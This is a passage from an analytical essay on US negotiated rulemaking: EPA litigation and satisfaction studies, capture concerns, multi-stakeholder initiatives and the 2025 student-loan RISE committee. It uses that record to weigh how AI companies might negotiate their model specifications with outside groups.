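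The sample is so small that one rule out of 12 changes the average by 137 days. Kerwin and Furlong also studied rules that entered the tracking system in the late 1980s, whereas the EPA was still finishing negotiated rules in 1996. If the agency had become slower in the meantime, the comparison would understate any time that negotiation saved. Coglianese acknowledged that it would help to extend Kerwin and Furlong's study to later years. The data don't rule out a modest saving, but they give little reason to expect one. The Department of Education, which had finished six negotiated rules, also told ACUS that negotiation had saved no significant time.

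### What the agencies spent

Negotiation packs the work on a rule into a shorter period. A rule that takes three years may have been worked on throughout, or set aside while people did other things. According to a 1987 EPA report, the managers who negotiated for the agency gave those rules far more time than they would ordinarily give a single rule. The agency also calculated that its first seven negotiations had added more than $650,000 to its costs.

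The EPA's first study of those seven negotiations was more favorable. According to Freeman and Langbein, the EPA calculated that it had spent about half the usual time and money on collecting and analyzing data and responding to comments. Both findings can be true, since the agency may have spent more on the negotiations and less on these other tasks. But the savings cover only those tasks, so they don't show that negotiation was cheaper overall.

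The other participants also spent more. In preliminary results that Coglianese cites, Kerwin and Laura Langbein found that participants in negotiated rulemaking used about six times as much professional staff time as participants in ordinary rulemaking. This was hardest on small groups. Large businesses reported spending an average of $432,000 on research and more than $250,000 on consultants and lawyers for each negotiation. By comparison, challenging a major EPA rule in court typically cost an industry group $150,000 to $250,000. Some of the research might have been necessary anyway, but a business that joined a negotiation only to avoid a lawsuit would probably have lost money.

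### What the lawsuits were about

One of the six challenged rules required cleaner gasoline in cities with bad smog. The EPA brought together oil companies, carmakers, producers of renewable fuels and environmentalists. The *New York Times* praised their agreement as a model in 1991, and one trade publication called it "nearly litigation-proof". The American Petroleum Institute and Texaco filed challenges within ten days of the final rule's publication in 1994. They objected that the EPA would publish data about individual refiners they wanted to keep confidential. Two other oil companies objected to technical limits in the rule. An association of tank-truck companies, which was not on the committee, objected that its members would be liable if the fuel they carried did not meet the standards. Venezuela and Brazil later won a complaint at the World Trade Organization that the rule discriminated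 against foreign refiners.

Coglianese describes similar disputes over the other rules. Chemical companies helped negotiate the equipment-leak rule and then challenged parts of it, including a requirement for compressors. An EPA official told Coglianese he had noticed during the talks that the industry was overlooking the compressors. After a negotiation over drinking water, the American Water Works Association challenged a testing procedure that had not been in the proposed rule, but dropped its case a few months later. Both industry and environmental groups challenged a rule on injecting hazardous waste underground. The makers of asbestos products, as described earlier, sued over the rule on asbestos in schools.

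The dispute over wood furniture is especially relevant to Harter's reply. Environmentalists on the negotiating committee worried that manufacturers would replace the chemicals the rule covered with others that were just as dangerous. The committee agreed to include a list of substances "of potential concern", and three chemical trade associations that had no seat on the committee then challenged the list.

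Harter argued that no lawsuit had challenged anything a committee had actually agreed to. This seems fair for the drinking-water case, where the members could hardly have agreed to a procedure that the EPA added later. It is less convincing for the compressor case, since the companies signed a text that covered compressors, even if they hadn't thought it through. It seems wrong for the furniture rule, because the outsiders sued over something the committee had deliberately included.

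We also can't apply Harter's test to ordinary rules, because without an agreement we can't separate lawsuits over agreed points from other lawsuits. Leaving out suits over points the negotiators missed or the agency added lowers the litigation rate for negotiated rules, but we have no equivalent rate for ordinary rules. Harter's argument is better evidence that people who make a deal usually stand by it than that negotiated rules stay out of court.

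Harter also objected, according to Coglianese, that the study ignored differences between lawsuits. Some challenges are fairly mild. A group may have only 45 days to challenge a drinking-water rule, so it sometimes files just to keep the option open while it talks to the agency. Judges decided only two of the six cases, those on asbestos and underground waste. But judges don't decide most challenges to ordinary rules either. They decided only 29% of the EPA cases filed in the federal appeals court in Washington from 1979 to 1990. The challenges to negotiated rules weren't obviously milder, since each case combined an average of 3.7 petitions from different parties, compared with 3.0 for EPA rules in general.

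The court challenges to six of the 12 negotiated rules are poor evidence that negotiation causes lawsuits, but better evidence that it doesn't prevent many. If each negotiated rule had the same 35% chance of a challenge as other significant rules, independently of the rest, six or more of the 12 would end up in court about 21% of the time. If negotiation had cut that risk in half, to 17.5%, six or more would end up there only about 1% of the time.

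### Did the EPA choose unusually difficult rules?

All of these comparisons could mislead us if the rules the EPA chose to negotiate were unusual. If it chose the ones most likely to be contested, a 50% rate of lawsuits might be a success.

Coglianese thought the bias probably went the other way. The EPA's guidelines called for negotiation when few parties were involved, a deadline was near and nobody would have to compromise a fundamental value. The agency did not negotiate its national air-quality standards for ozone and particulates, which affect many industries. An EPA report described the rules it negotiated as "second-tier". The agency also rejected or gave up on negotiation for two rules, one on fuel additives and one on nitrogen oxides, and both later ended up in court.

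He also compared rules of similar importance. Of the EPA's 12 negotiated rules, four counted as "major", mostly because they would cost the economy at least $100 million a year. People challenged three of those four (75%) in court, compared with 57% of major rules under the two statutes, and three of the eight less important ones (37.5%), compared with 30% of similar ordinary rules. The groups are tiny, but negotiated rules weren't challenged less often in either one.

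One of the EPA's criteria, though, may have favored rules that were more likely to end up in court. The agency looked for parties who were likely to negotiate "as an alternative to litigation". Coglianese lists this among the signs that a rule would stay out of court, but parties whose obvious alternative is a lawsuit are also the most likely to sue if the talks disappoint them. The EPA may therefore have chosen rules with few parties, which makes agreement easier, but with parties who were unusually ready to sue. We can't tell how far these effects cancel out. A better test would be to negotiate a random half of a list of suitable rules, and no agency had done that.

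### How an agreement can start a new dispute

Coglianese argued that people who had agreed on a rule might still end up fighting over it because negotiation can create disputes that ordinary rulemaking does not.

Some disputes are about membership. Anyone can comment in ordinary rulemaking, but when an agency forms a committee, the groups it leaves out have a new complaint and a reason to look harder at the result. The asbestos talks stopped for a while because more parties wanted to join. Schuck and Kochevar report that in 2002 four nonprofit organizations and a parent sued the Department of Education over the makeup of a committee on school standards. The court held that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, so it did not rule on the committee itself.

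Still, a group without a seat on the committee may sue for unrelated reasons. The truckers would probably have objected to their new liability no matter who wrote the rule. Their case shows that a committee can't prevent lawsuits by people who aren't on it, but the committee may not have caused the suit.

Other disputes are about what the parties agreed to. The gasoline agreement did not mention nitrogen oxide limits for the second phase of the program. When the EPA imposed such limits, the American Petroleum Institute objected that they were inconsistent with the deal. The EPA replied that the committee had dealt only with the first phase, so the agency was free to act on the second. After the drinking-water talks, an environmental group accused the water utilities of backing away from strict limits on contaminants. The utilities thought they had agreed to support those limits only once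 the EPA had better data. The parties in such disputes may all be sincere, since a text is easier to agree on if it leaves out the hard questions.

An agency can also depart from the agreement. The gasoline negotiators agreed on their rule in 1991, but the Bush and Clinton administrations took a close interest in it, and the EPA issued a companion rule that favored ethanol. The oil companies felt betrayed. A court struck down the ethanol rule in 1995 and later ordered the government to pay $237,997 of the American Petroleum Institute's legal fees. Coglianese suggests that people resent losing something they thought they had won, especially if they made concessions to get it.

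The student-loan case discussed earlier, *USA Group Loan Services v. Riley* (1996), shows how little a disappointed negotiator can do about this. The companies compared their talks with the Department of Education to collective bargaining, which ends in a contract. Judge Posner rejected the comparison because, as Schuck and Kochevar explain, the Act does not provide for a binding contract.

Private parties can bind themselves a little more firmly. On the EPA's wood-stove committee, every party except the agency promised not to challenge the final rule if it was consistent with the agreed text. No one challenged the rule in court. Such a promise can prevent lawsuits by the people who sign it, as long as the agency keeps to the text, but it doesn't stop outsiders from suing.

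Many people can also change a rule after a committee has agreed on it. The agency writes an official explanation and has to consider the public's comments. The White House may ask for changes, and Congress may amend the underlying law. Coglianese compared keeping a consensus together under these conditions to "building a house of cards". He recognized that such changes may be desirable, and the defenders of negotiated rulemaking in the previous section relied on these later stages to protect everyone who had no seat on the committee.

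Coglianese's third explanation for the poor results is that ordinary rulemaking was already less hostile than reformers thought. Agency staff talk to interest groups throughout the process, and people don't sue over most rules. Negotiation had much less room to reduce lawsuits from a baseline of 35% than it would have had from 80%.

### Why agencies negotiated less

In 1993 President Clinton told 18 departments and agencies to find at least one rule to negotiate the following year or explain why they couldn't. Negotiation later became less common. The legal scholar Jeffrey Lubbers counted 63 negotiating committees from 1991 to 1999 and 22 from 2000 to 2007. Schuck and Kochevar repeated his search for December 2007 to April 2013 and found 13 announcements.

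Agencies' voluntary use of negotiation fell even faster. Congress had required 23 of the 63 committees in the 1990s, 15 of the 22 in the next eight years, and 11 of the 13 in the five years or so after that. So agencies chose to negotiate 40 times in the first period, seven times in the second, and twice in the last.

Staff time and money are part of the explanation. An agency has to pay for a convener, a facilitator and often technical studies before it has a proposed rule, and it may still face a lawsuit. It can often learn what the parties want from ordinary meetings. In 2001 an EPA official said the agency had moved toward public meetings and workshops. Lubbers objected that such meetings are less likely to produce rule text that everyone accepts.

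A negotiating committee generally has to comply with the Federal Advisory Committee Act, so the agency must formally charter it and the committee must meet in public. These requirements protect outsiders, but they also make it harder to start a negotiation or speak frankly. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has sometimes waived the Act for negotiations it required.

The White House is another obstacle. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the president's budget office, reviews important rules before agencies publish them. In 2021 the Congressional Research Service listed a perceived lack of support from this office, along with the cost, among the reasons agencies negotiated less. Negotiators who spend months trading concessions have good reason to worry that a reviewer who took no part can ask the agency to undo one of them. Coglianese cites one press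 report that the first Bush administration's involvement led the EPA to give up its negotiation over nitrogen oxides.

Lubbers also blamed the 1995 closure of ACUS, which had been the procedure's main institutional supporter. ACUS reopened in 2010, but negotiated rules were still few up to 2013, so the reopening apparently wasn't enough to bring negotiation back. In 2017 ACUS commissioned a study by Cheryl Blake and Reeve Bull and then updated its recommendations on the subject.

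Agencies may have used negotiation less because they learned that it doesn't work, or because it mostly worked well for other people. The agency pays for the talks, but many of the benefits go to participants, who get better information or a rule they can accept. Freeman and Langbein think such benefits matter more than time or lawsuits. Harter likewise argued in 2000 that negotiation produced better rules, although Coglianese answered that there was no credible evidence for this.

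### Can an AI specification wait that long?

Companies revise their AI specifications much faster than agencies negotiate rules. OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024, released a major revision in February 2025, and added the principles for teenagers that December. If an agency had announced a committee the day the first version appeared and taken 651 days, the median for the 35 federal rules, its final rule would have come out in February 2026, after both changes. At the EPA's average of 1,013 days, the rule would be due in February 2027.

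Anthropic has moved more slowly. It published a constitution for Claude in May 2023 and replaced it with a much longer one in January 2026. Even so, an EPA negotiation of average length that began when the first constitution was published would have ended just after the second.

A company could negotiate faster than the EPA because it wouldn't have to publish a proposal, answer public comments or wait for the White House. The bargaining itself can be fairly quick. In 1991 the operators of a power plant near the Grand Canyon and several environmental groups agreed on pollution limits for the plant in two months. The equipment-leak committee held its last open meeting about 14 months after the EPA announced the committee, but the final rule took almost four more years. Skipping the later stages would leave outsiders with less protection, though. Five irrigation districts that bought electricity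 from the Grand Canyon plant had no part in the agreement, but they could at least challenge the resulting rule in court, although they lost.

A committee could also save time by negotiating only the questions that change slowly. Whether a chatbot may encourage a child to keep secrets from her parents will probably matter for many years, while the details of its memory may change with the next model. The parties could settle the first question and leave the second to the developer, but this would make disputes like the one over nitrogen oxides more likely. If the developer later released a feature nobody had thought of during the talks, it could say the agreement left it free to do so, and a parents' group could say it would never have signed on those terms.

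## Did participants find the process fair, and who had influence?

Negotiation did little to keep the EPA out of court, but most people who sat on the negotiating committees thought well of the process. Coglianese noted that before the 1990s, the evidence about participants' views was mostly case studies and the opinions of people who already favored negotiation. Cornelius Kerwin and Laura Langbein then interviewed participants in two phases and completed their reports in 1993 and 1997. ACUS paid for the first phase and the EPA for the second. Freeman and Langbein summarized the results and concluded that negotiation led participants to see the rules as more legitimate, without giving powerful interests more control than they already had. The evidence for greater legitimacy is stronger than the evidence about control.

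### How participants rated the process

In the first phase, Kerwin and Langbein telephoned 101 participants in eight EPA negotiations, including those on wood stoves, asbestos in schools and cleaner gasoline. They spoke to someone from each major interest on every committee, including the agency. Most of the questions were open-ended, such as what the person had learned, and the researchers sorted the answers into categories afterwards. They also asked participants to rate the rule from -5 ("could not be worse") to +5 ("could not be better").

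The average rating for the process was 2.1, and 79% of participants rated it above zero. These ratings are hard to interpret alone, because people might like any procedure that lets them help write a rule. In the second phase, Kerwin and Langbein therefore put the same questions to 51 people who had taken part in six ordinary EPA rulemakings, on subjects such as lead smelters, stormwater and oil refineries. They chose rules that were similar to the negotiated ones in date, complexity, depth of disagreement and other respects. Each person described only one rule, and nobody had to say which procedure was better.

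| Average rating, from -5 to +5 | Ordinary rules | Negotiated rules |
|---|---:|---:|
| The process overall | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| The person's own experience | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Benefits of the rule to the person's organization | -0.1 | 2.0 |
| Quality of the scientific analysis | -0.4 | 1.6 |
| Economic efficiency of the rule | -0.5 | 1.5 |
| The EPA's ability to implement the rule equitably | 0.0 | 2.2 |
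| The EPA's ability to implement the rule at all | 0.9 | 1.6 |

All of these differences except the last were statistically significant. The negotiators also learned more. About a fifth of the people in ordinary rulemaking said they had learned nothing new, but no negotiator said so. The negotiators learned mostly from one another, while the others relied on the EPA.

The high ratings might only mean that negotiators got rules they liked. Kerwin and Langbein checked this with a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. They controlled for how much each person thought the rule benefited their organization, how efficient they thought it was, what kind of organization they came from and several other factors. Negotiation still scored 2.5 points higher.

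That is more than the original gap of 1.8 points. By a rough calculation from the published averages, adjusting for gains and efficiency narrows the gap by about 1.2 points, as expected. But the regression also adjusts for how complicated each rule was and how clearly participants understood the issues, and those two adjustments together widen the gap by about two points.

Kerwin and Langbein measured how complicated a rule was by counting the issues and opposing sides that participants mentioned. If the EPA chose more complicated rules for negotiation, as they concluded, it is right to adjust for complexity and credit negotiation for satisfying people despite it. But people who have spent months listening to one another's objections may notice more issues, in which case the adjustment would make negotiation look better than it was. These explanations are hard to tell apart with only 14 rules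 in the two groups and much higher complexity scores for the negotiated ones. The satisfaction that perceived gains don't explain could be worth as little as half a point or as much as two and a half.

The results were also much closer when Kerwin and Langbein asked whether taking part had been worth it. The benefits at least equaled the costs for 85% of negotiators and 76% of people in ordinary rulemaking, a difference that was not statistically significant. Negotiators benefited more from the process, but they also reported devoting 26% of their organization's available resources to the rule, compared with 14% in ordinary rulemaking.

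Most of the sixfold difference in staff time mentioned earlier came from EPA's own hours. Negotiators reported an average of 2,224 hours of professional work, and participants in ordinary rulemakings reported 378. But the first group included EPA staff and the second did not, because the agency runs an ordinary rulemaking and isn't a participant in it. When Kerwin and Langbein allowed for this, the gap fell to 138 hours and was no longer statistically significant.

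### Is satisfaction the same as legitimacy?

Freeman and Langbein call the higher satisfaction a "legitimacy benefit". They think it came partly from better rules and partly from meeting face to face and having a real chance to change the text, although they admit the data don't identify the exact cause. Their explanation fits earlier work by the psychologists E. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler, who found that people think better of a procedure if they can take part and the decision-makers consider their views.

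Lind and Tyler also reported that compliance was particularly low when a rule-maker persuaded people to take part in a procedure and then adopted an unfair rule. An AI company that held months of talks with its critics and then published an unfair text might be worse off than if it had never invited them.

Kerwin and Langbein interviewed only people who took part. A similar survey about a deal between two organizations, such as the one between OpenAI and Common Sense Media, could find that every participant was satisfied without including any teenagers.

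The sample also contained few people whose negotiations had failed. Only one of the eight committees ended without a consensus proposal. By Coglianese's count, more than a quarter of the negotiations across all federal agencies that had ended by the close of 1996 did so before the committee agreed. Six of the 101 interviews were with participants in the talks on injecting hazardous waste underground, which the EPA suspended, compared with 20 from the cleaner-gasoline talks. People would probably give lower ratings just after a year of their work had ended without agreement.

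Coglianese suggested another possible bias, that participants gave favorable ratings because they had put in a lot of effort and didn't like to think they had wasted it. Freeman and Langbein answer that the participants were experienced and quite willing to complain. Ninety-five percent of the negotiators named something they disliked, most often the risk and uncertainty, such as having to make concessions that their own members might reject. Some participants said that success mattered more to them the longer and harder the group worked, but Kerwin and Langbein found no sign that this commitment affected the ratings.

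Freeman and Langbein also argue that it doesn't matter why people are satisfied unless something is wrong with the reason itself. This is a good argument if the aim is a rule that the parties will accept, but a poor one if we want to use their satisfaction as evidence that the process was fair, since people could come to approve of an unfair process just because they worked hard at it.

Satisfied participants can also write a bad rule. In The Regulatory Review's *Satisfaction Is Not the Same as Policy Success*, Coglianese cites the gasoline rule, which every member of the committee signed. The negotiation would have counted as a success in a survey taken on the day of the signing, but the main additive in the new gasoline, MTBE, turned out to be leaking into groundwater across the country, and legislators and regulators moved to ban it. The EPA might have made the same mistake without a committee,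 so this doesn't show that negotiation leads to worse rules.

Coglianese adds that regulation is supposed to make companies do things they would rather not do, so if they come away pleased, the rule may be too weak. That seems a fair reason for suspicion, but a company can also be pleased because the committee found a cheaper way to reach the same goal. Telling which happened requires looking at the rule's effects. In *Is Satisfaction Success?*, Coglianese (2002) recommends doing this, and judging ways of involving the public by how effective, efficient and equitable the resulting decisions are. Kerwin and Langbein's interviews can't show whether the rules were too weak, because they recorded what participants thought of the rules and not what the rules did.

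### Who seemed to have too much influence?

Kerwin and Langbein asked whether any party had disproportionate influence while the EPA was developing the rule. After a negotiation 48% of people said yes, and after ordinary rulemaking 44% did. Another 27% of negotiators said that somebody had taken up too much of the discussion but had not gained influence by it. (Freeman and Langbein give the 48% and 27% the other way round in one passage. If that version is right, negotiation did better than the ordinary procedure.)

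Those who saw too much influence gave these answers when the interviewers asked who had it:

| Party with too much influence | Ordinary rules | Negotiated rules |
|---|---:|---:|
| Business | 22% | 27% |
| The EPA | 32% | 25% |
| Environmental groups | 9% | 17% |
| State and local government | 9% | 12% |
| Others | 28% | 19% |

The two columns don't differ significantly, but a survey this small could miss quite a large difference. The column for ordinary rules is based on 22 answers, so the 9% for environmental groups is two answers.

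People did explain the influence differently in the two processes. In ordinary rulemaking, 63% of the explanations concerned the EPA's bias, its strategic position or someone's access to it. For negotiated rules the share was 30%, and another 26% concerned a party that was noisy or good at negotiating, which nobody had mentioned for ordinary rules. Negotiation may therefore shift some power from people who know the right officials to people who are good in meetings. An advocacy group with a skilled negotiator would gain from this, but a parent who had never sat on a committee might not.

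Participants in the two procedures also reported having influence at different stages. Two-thirds of negotiators thought they had a major or moderate effect on the proposed rule, twice the share in ordinary rulemaking. Of those who answered, 65% of the people in ordinary rulemaking thought they had a major or moderate effect on the changes made after the EPA published the proposal, compared with 32% of negotiators. When Kerwin and Langbein combined the two stages, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

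Freeman and Langbein take this as evidence that the EPA was equally responsive under both procedures, and that negotiators were not satisfied simply because they had captured the agency. If they had captured it, they should have reported more influence overall. The argument is sensible, but only 28 negotiators and 20 other people answered both questions about their own influence. With so few people, a result that isn't statistically significant does not come close to proving that the two procedures are the same.

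The survey also can't detect an important kind of capture, in which committee members have equal influence over a rule that burdens people outside the committee. The members of the gasoline committee could all have described their talks as balanced, and the survey would not have reached the tank-truck companies that objected to the rule from outside.

### What small groups lacked

Deciding whether to join was hard for 42% of representatives from environmental groups, compared with 23% of those from business. Only 10% of all participants called the decision difficult and 14% gave a mixed answer, so the figures for the two groups probably include both kinds of answer. Groups found the decision hard if they had little money or did not know or trust the procedure.

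The biggest gap was in information. Representatives reported having all the information they needed in 70% of the answers from business, 36% of those from the EPA and none of those from environmentalists. Environmentalists mostly lacked scientific and technical information. Businesses could often get what they needed from their own staff, but smaller groups had to rely on others, including the people they were negotiating against. The most common reason participants gave for missing information, at 31%, was that somebody had it and didn't share it.

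Environmental groups also estimated that they had used half of their available resources on a negotiation, while the average for all participants was about a quarter. There were too few participants of each type for this difference to be statistically significant, but a group with five employees could plausibly use half of its capacity on one committee.

Environmental representatives (41%) and small-business representatives (33%) were more likely than those from other businesses (8%) and state governments (4%) to think their participation had little or no influence on the proposed rule. This fits the fear that groups with more experts and money get the rules they want.

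Freeman and Langbein accept that these inequalities exist but deny that negotiation makes them worse. They report that small groups also felt short of resources in ordinary rulemaking, thought they had less effect on the changes between the proposed and final rules, and disliked both procedures about equally. Environmental groups were even slightly more likely to have too much influence after a negotiation, as the table shows. They conclude that negotiation might allow partial capture, but no more than ordinary rulemaking does.

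For the claim about small groups' dislikes, Freeman and Langbein relied on a draft paper of Langbein's from 2000. The published version, *Responsive bureaus, equity, and regulatory negotiation* (Langbein, 2002), again compared negotiated with ordinary rulemaking at the EPA. The agency appeared more responsive when it negotiated, as supporters of negotiation would expect. But Langbein found inequality under both procedures and concluded that the outcomes of negotiated rules "may be more unequal". The finding is cautious, but Langbein was one of the two researchers who ran the original study and had argued for using negotiation more often. It makes Freeman and Langbein's statement that there was "no evidence" of greater capture look too strong.

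Both conclusions could be partly true. A committee can give every member more attention than a written comment would get, and still give the most to members who bring their own engineers. A small group might then be right to join, even though the trade association gains more attention than it does.

### How much influence does business have without negotiation?

In ordinary rulemaking, the baseline for comparison, anyone may comment on a proposed rule, but business apparently has the most influence. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, examined over 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them. They found that comments from business influenced the final rules and that other comments did not. Business had more influence when it submitted a larger share of the comments.

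Yackee and Yackee studied comments on rules that agencies had already drafted, while Kerwin and Langbein asked people for their impressions of the whole process, so we can't tell which procedure is worse by comparing their results. Business comments might also have more effect because they contain more usable data. Still, a critic of negotiation can't assume that the public's interests are safe if the agency just publishes a draft and takes comments.

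Congress may not correct the imbalance either, although defenders of negotiated rulemaking count on it to keep agencies accountable. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns aimed at agencies, reports that lobbying coalitions do better when more members of Congress support them. But legislators disproportionately support coalitions led by business and other private interests, rather than the public-interest coalitions that run most of the campaigns.

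A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, had long agreed with a judge that negotiated rulemaking was "the final confirmation" of the theory that industries capture their regulators. The reviewer still held that view after reading newer research, but added that regulated firms seem to have captured ordinary rulemaking too, so we may have to choose between two kinds of capture.

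*Regulatory Democracy Reconsidered*, Woods's study of how governments involve the public in environmental regulation, gives one reason to think that the choice still matters. Woods found that procedures giving people direct access to rulemaking reduced the costs that regulation imposed on industry. For the agencies that write the rules, this effect did not seem to depend on how powerful industry and environmental groups were. Negotiated rulemaking gives very direct access, so it might have the same effect. Lower costs aren't necessarily a sign of capture, since a rule can cost less because it is better designed. But industry could be expected to gain from direct access even where its opponents are strong.

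### What happens when companies share control voluntarily?

Negotiations run by the EPA include a public agency, so multi-stakeholder initiatives may be a closer comparison for an AI company that convenes its own critics. These are voluntary bodies in which companies and advocacy groups, and sometimes governments, agree on standards for an industry. The Forest Stewardship Council and Fairtrade International are well-known examples. Many of these bodies began in the 1990s and 2000s, after campaigns against sweatshops and deforestation, and more than 10,000 companies have joined at least one.

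MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) reviewed 40 multi-stakeholder initiatives, drawing on a decade of work by the organization. Its staff interviewed hundreds of people, including employees of the initiatives and people whose rights the standards were meant to protect. They also observed meetings and read more than 1,500 pages of procedures and policies. They concluded that the initiatives can be useful for building trust, learning and experimenting, but have failed to hold companies to account or protect people from abuse.

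Nearly all the initiatives that published the makeup of their main governing body had both industry and advocacy groups on it. Only 13% had any members from the populations their standards affected, such as farmworkers or people living near a mine, and those members were never a majority. Advocacy groups were supposed to speak for these populations, but MSI Integrity found that the groups, especially those from poorer countries, often had too little money and technical expertise to challenge companies.

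The decision rules made this worse. An advocacy group that wanted a stronger standard usually needed a majority or a consensus, which required support from some of the companies it wanted to restrain. Companies could also use up the advocates' limited resources by delaying. Blocking a reform leaves companies doing what they did before, as it does in talks that a company convenes with its critics. A veto therefore helps companies avoid good new rules, even though it also protects small groups from bad ones.

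The standards were often weak as a result. More than half of eight prominent supply-chain initiatives mentioned a living or fair wage, but only one required employers to pay a living wage by a fixed date. A shopper who sees "fair" on a label is unlikely to read the technical documents and find this out. A chatbot developer could likewise advertise that it had agreed on its rules with child-safety groups, and few parents would check whether the rules required anything new.

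The overall verdict of failure goes somewhat beyond the evidence. MSI Integrity did not compare industries that had an initiative with similar ones that didn't, so it can't show how workers would have fared without one. It also acknowledges that its conclusions may not apply equally to every initiative. In the previous five years, only five of the 20 oldest initiatives had directly measured their effects on the people they were meant to protect, so there was little evidence of success or of failure. Nearly all of the 40 dealt with physical goods or raw materials, and just one specialized in technology. By the time the review came out, MSI Integrity had decided to promote companies owned and run by workers and communities, which is a reason to be careful with its broader claims about corporations.

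Anyone can check the findings on board membership and the standards' requirements against published documents, so these findings don't depend on those claims. They also fit Kerwin and Langbein's interviews, in which the groups with the least money and expertise were the least likely to think they had changed anything.

### Would money and experts help?

The obvious remedy is to pay small groups to take part, and the EPA did some of this. In Kerwin and Langbein's first phase, 13% of participants reported getting money from the agency, and another 13% reported getting information or data. But Congress has barred the EPA from funding outside parties in rulemaking, and the agency interprets the ban as starting when it publishes the proposed rule. The funding therefore stops at the point when trade associations can go back to lobbying the agency individually. Small businesses and environmental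 groups were the most likely to report doing little or nothing at that stage.

Freeman and Langbein recommend giving poorer groups more money and technical support. They also recommend keeping the committee going until the final rule comes out, so that its members can see what the others are asking for. And they suggest adding an economist or policy analyst to speak for consumers and voters whom no organization represents.

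The interviews partly support the idea of shared technical staff. Participants reported settling nearly 80% of the issues by negotiating or looking at objective data, and some committees held presentations to give everyone a minimum level of technical knowledge. But several people found the volume of information hard to absorb. Giving a small group more documents may not help much unless someone who works for the group can explain which ones matter.

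There is less evidence that any of this would change the content of a rule. Kerwin and Langbein did not compare groups that had funding with similar groups that had none. They found that, after allowing for other factors, participants who had all the information they needed rated the process about the same as those who didn't. But ratings of the process are a poor guide to who gained from it, so better-informed groups may still win better terms. A straightforward experiment would be to fund some groups and not others, and compare how much of what they asked for ended up in the text.

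MSI Integrity would go further and put the affected people in charge. It points to "worker-driven" programs, which workers design themselves and whose standards are legally enforceable. Workers in these programs don't need a company's vote each time they want to enforce a standard, so they depend less on the company's goodwill.

The information gap would probably be wider in talks about chatbots than it was at the EPA. An environmental group with enough money can hire a chemist to measure what comes out of a factory. A parents' group can hire an engineer to test a chatbot that is already on the market, but only the developer has records of what millions of teenagers have said to it and can test the next model before its release. A grant would pay for the engineer, but the developer would have to agree to provide access to the records, with protections for the teenagers' privacy, before the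 bargaining began.

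## Who takes part, and what happens to those left out?

Money, experts and access to data help people who already have a seat in the talks, but in negotiated rulemaking, deciding who gets a seat is mostly the convener's job. The convener has to narrow everyone a rule affects, possibly millions of people, to a couple of dozen negotiators at most.

The convener can start by listing the questions the rule has to answer and identifying who would disagree about each one. People who want the same answers to all the important questions can share a seat, but those who want opposite answers to even one probably can't. For example, parents may need more than one seat for the New York chatbot rule because they disagree about whether a chatbot should be allowed to keep a teenager's secrets. The convener then looks for someone to speak for each group, asks those people who else should take part, and continues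 until the people they suggest raise no new disagreements.

Some people may go unrepresented because they have no organization, such as those who will apply to nursing school in three years. Others may have an organization that speaks for them but doesn't answer to them. The body that sets up the talks may also choose members who suit it, especially if it acts as the convener itself. A US committee on student loans had some trouble of each kind in 2025, and its work ended up in court.

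### The student-loan committee

In July 2025 Congress abolished a program that let graduate students borrow up to the full cost of their degrees. Under the new caps, "professional" students may borrow $50,000 a year and $200,000 in total, and other graduate students $20,500 a year and $100,000 in total. Congress took its definition of a professional degree from an existing regulation, which AFL-CIO's *Complaint* (2026), filed by four labor organizations, quotes in full. Such a degree shows that a student has completed the academic requirements for beginning practice in a profession and has skill beyond the level of a bachelor's degree. The profession generally also requires a license. The regulation gives ten examples, including law, medicine and theology, introduced by the words "include but are not limited to".

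The law requires the Department of Education to negotiate changes to its student-loan rules. The public nominates negotiators, but the department selects them, according to the law firm Duane Morris (2025). The department also lists the constituencies that will have seats on the committee, which it named Reimagining and Improving Student Education (RISE).

The Department of Education's *2025 Reimagining and Improving Student Education Committee (RISE Committee) Negotiated Rulemaking* (2025) lists nine constituencies from outside the department. Public, private nonprofit and for-profit colleges had one seat each. The other six constituencies were state officials, loan companies, taxpayers, borrowers, borrowers with military service, and a combined group of legal-aid, consumer and civil-rights organizations. Nobody represented nursing or any other profession.

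These categories suited repayment, which made up most of the committee's agenda, because a nurse and a lawyer with student loans want much the same from a repayment plan. But borrowers' interests differed on which degrees should count as professional. The department's first proposal counted only the ten examples, so law students would get the higher limits and nursing students would not.

The department later gave reasons for excluding ten fields, among them nursing, teaching, social work and pilot training. The committee had room for all of them, since a seat for each would have doubled it from ten negotiators to 20, within the legal limit of 25. But this would also have added ten vetoes, so a single shared seat might have been more practical.

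There is only thin evidence that the department chose members to suit itself. In AAUW's *Letter to Urging U.S. Department of Educations Acting Under Secretary* (2025), a coalition of advocacy groups nominated people for an earlier loan committee that year. To represent state officials, it suggested someone from the Colorado attorney general's office and someone from Washington State's student-loan advocate. The Department of Education's *2025 Negotiated Rulemaking Public Service Loan Forgiveness* (2025) shows that the department picked two people from local prosecutors' offices instead. It also passed over both of the coalition's nominees for the borrowers' seat and chose the head of the company PeopleJoy, who later became the alternate for borrowers on RISE. Any convener has to turn down most nominees, so this doesn't prove bias. However, civil-rights groups had their own seat in the Department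 of Education's *2023 Negotiated Rulemaking Student Loan Debt Relief Committee* (2023) but had to share one on RISE.

### Who spoke for the nurses?

Several members argued for the excluded fields even though nobody had appointed them to. Deborah Lilly, a project manager at the insurer UnitedHealthcare who held the borrowers' seat, circulated a written objection the day after the department made its first proposal. She argued that the ten examples were "illustrative and not exhaustive" and warned that a fixed list would shut out students in health professions that require a license. Borrowers had not elected Lilly and could not replace her, but she identified the main legal problem seven months before the department published its final rule.

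Alex Holt, who represented taxpayers and worked for the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, also wanted a broader definition. According to Department of Education records, Holt and the legal-aid negotiators submitted one together in October. Their plan used the government's codes for courses of study and would have covered whole groups of related subjects, including health.

On November 5 the department called a private caucus with Holt and the three college representatives to discuss the definition. It called another the next morning and added the state officials. Neither caucus included Lilly or the legal-aid negotiators who had helped write the broader plan.

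After the first caucus, Undersecretary Nicholas Kent presented new text that added clinical psychology and some closely related programs. Jenna Colvin, who represented private nonprofit colleges, asked whether the new text left out doctorates in nursing practice and physical therapy, which the negotiators' plan would have covered. A department economist confirmed that it did. Colvin said she asked because the professional associations were watching but were "not here to be in the room", according to the Department of Education's *Reimagining and Improving Student Education (RISE) Session 2, Day 3, Afternoon* (2025).

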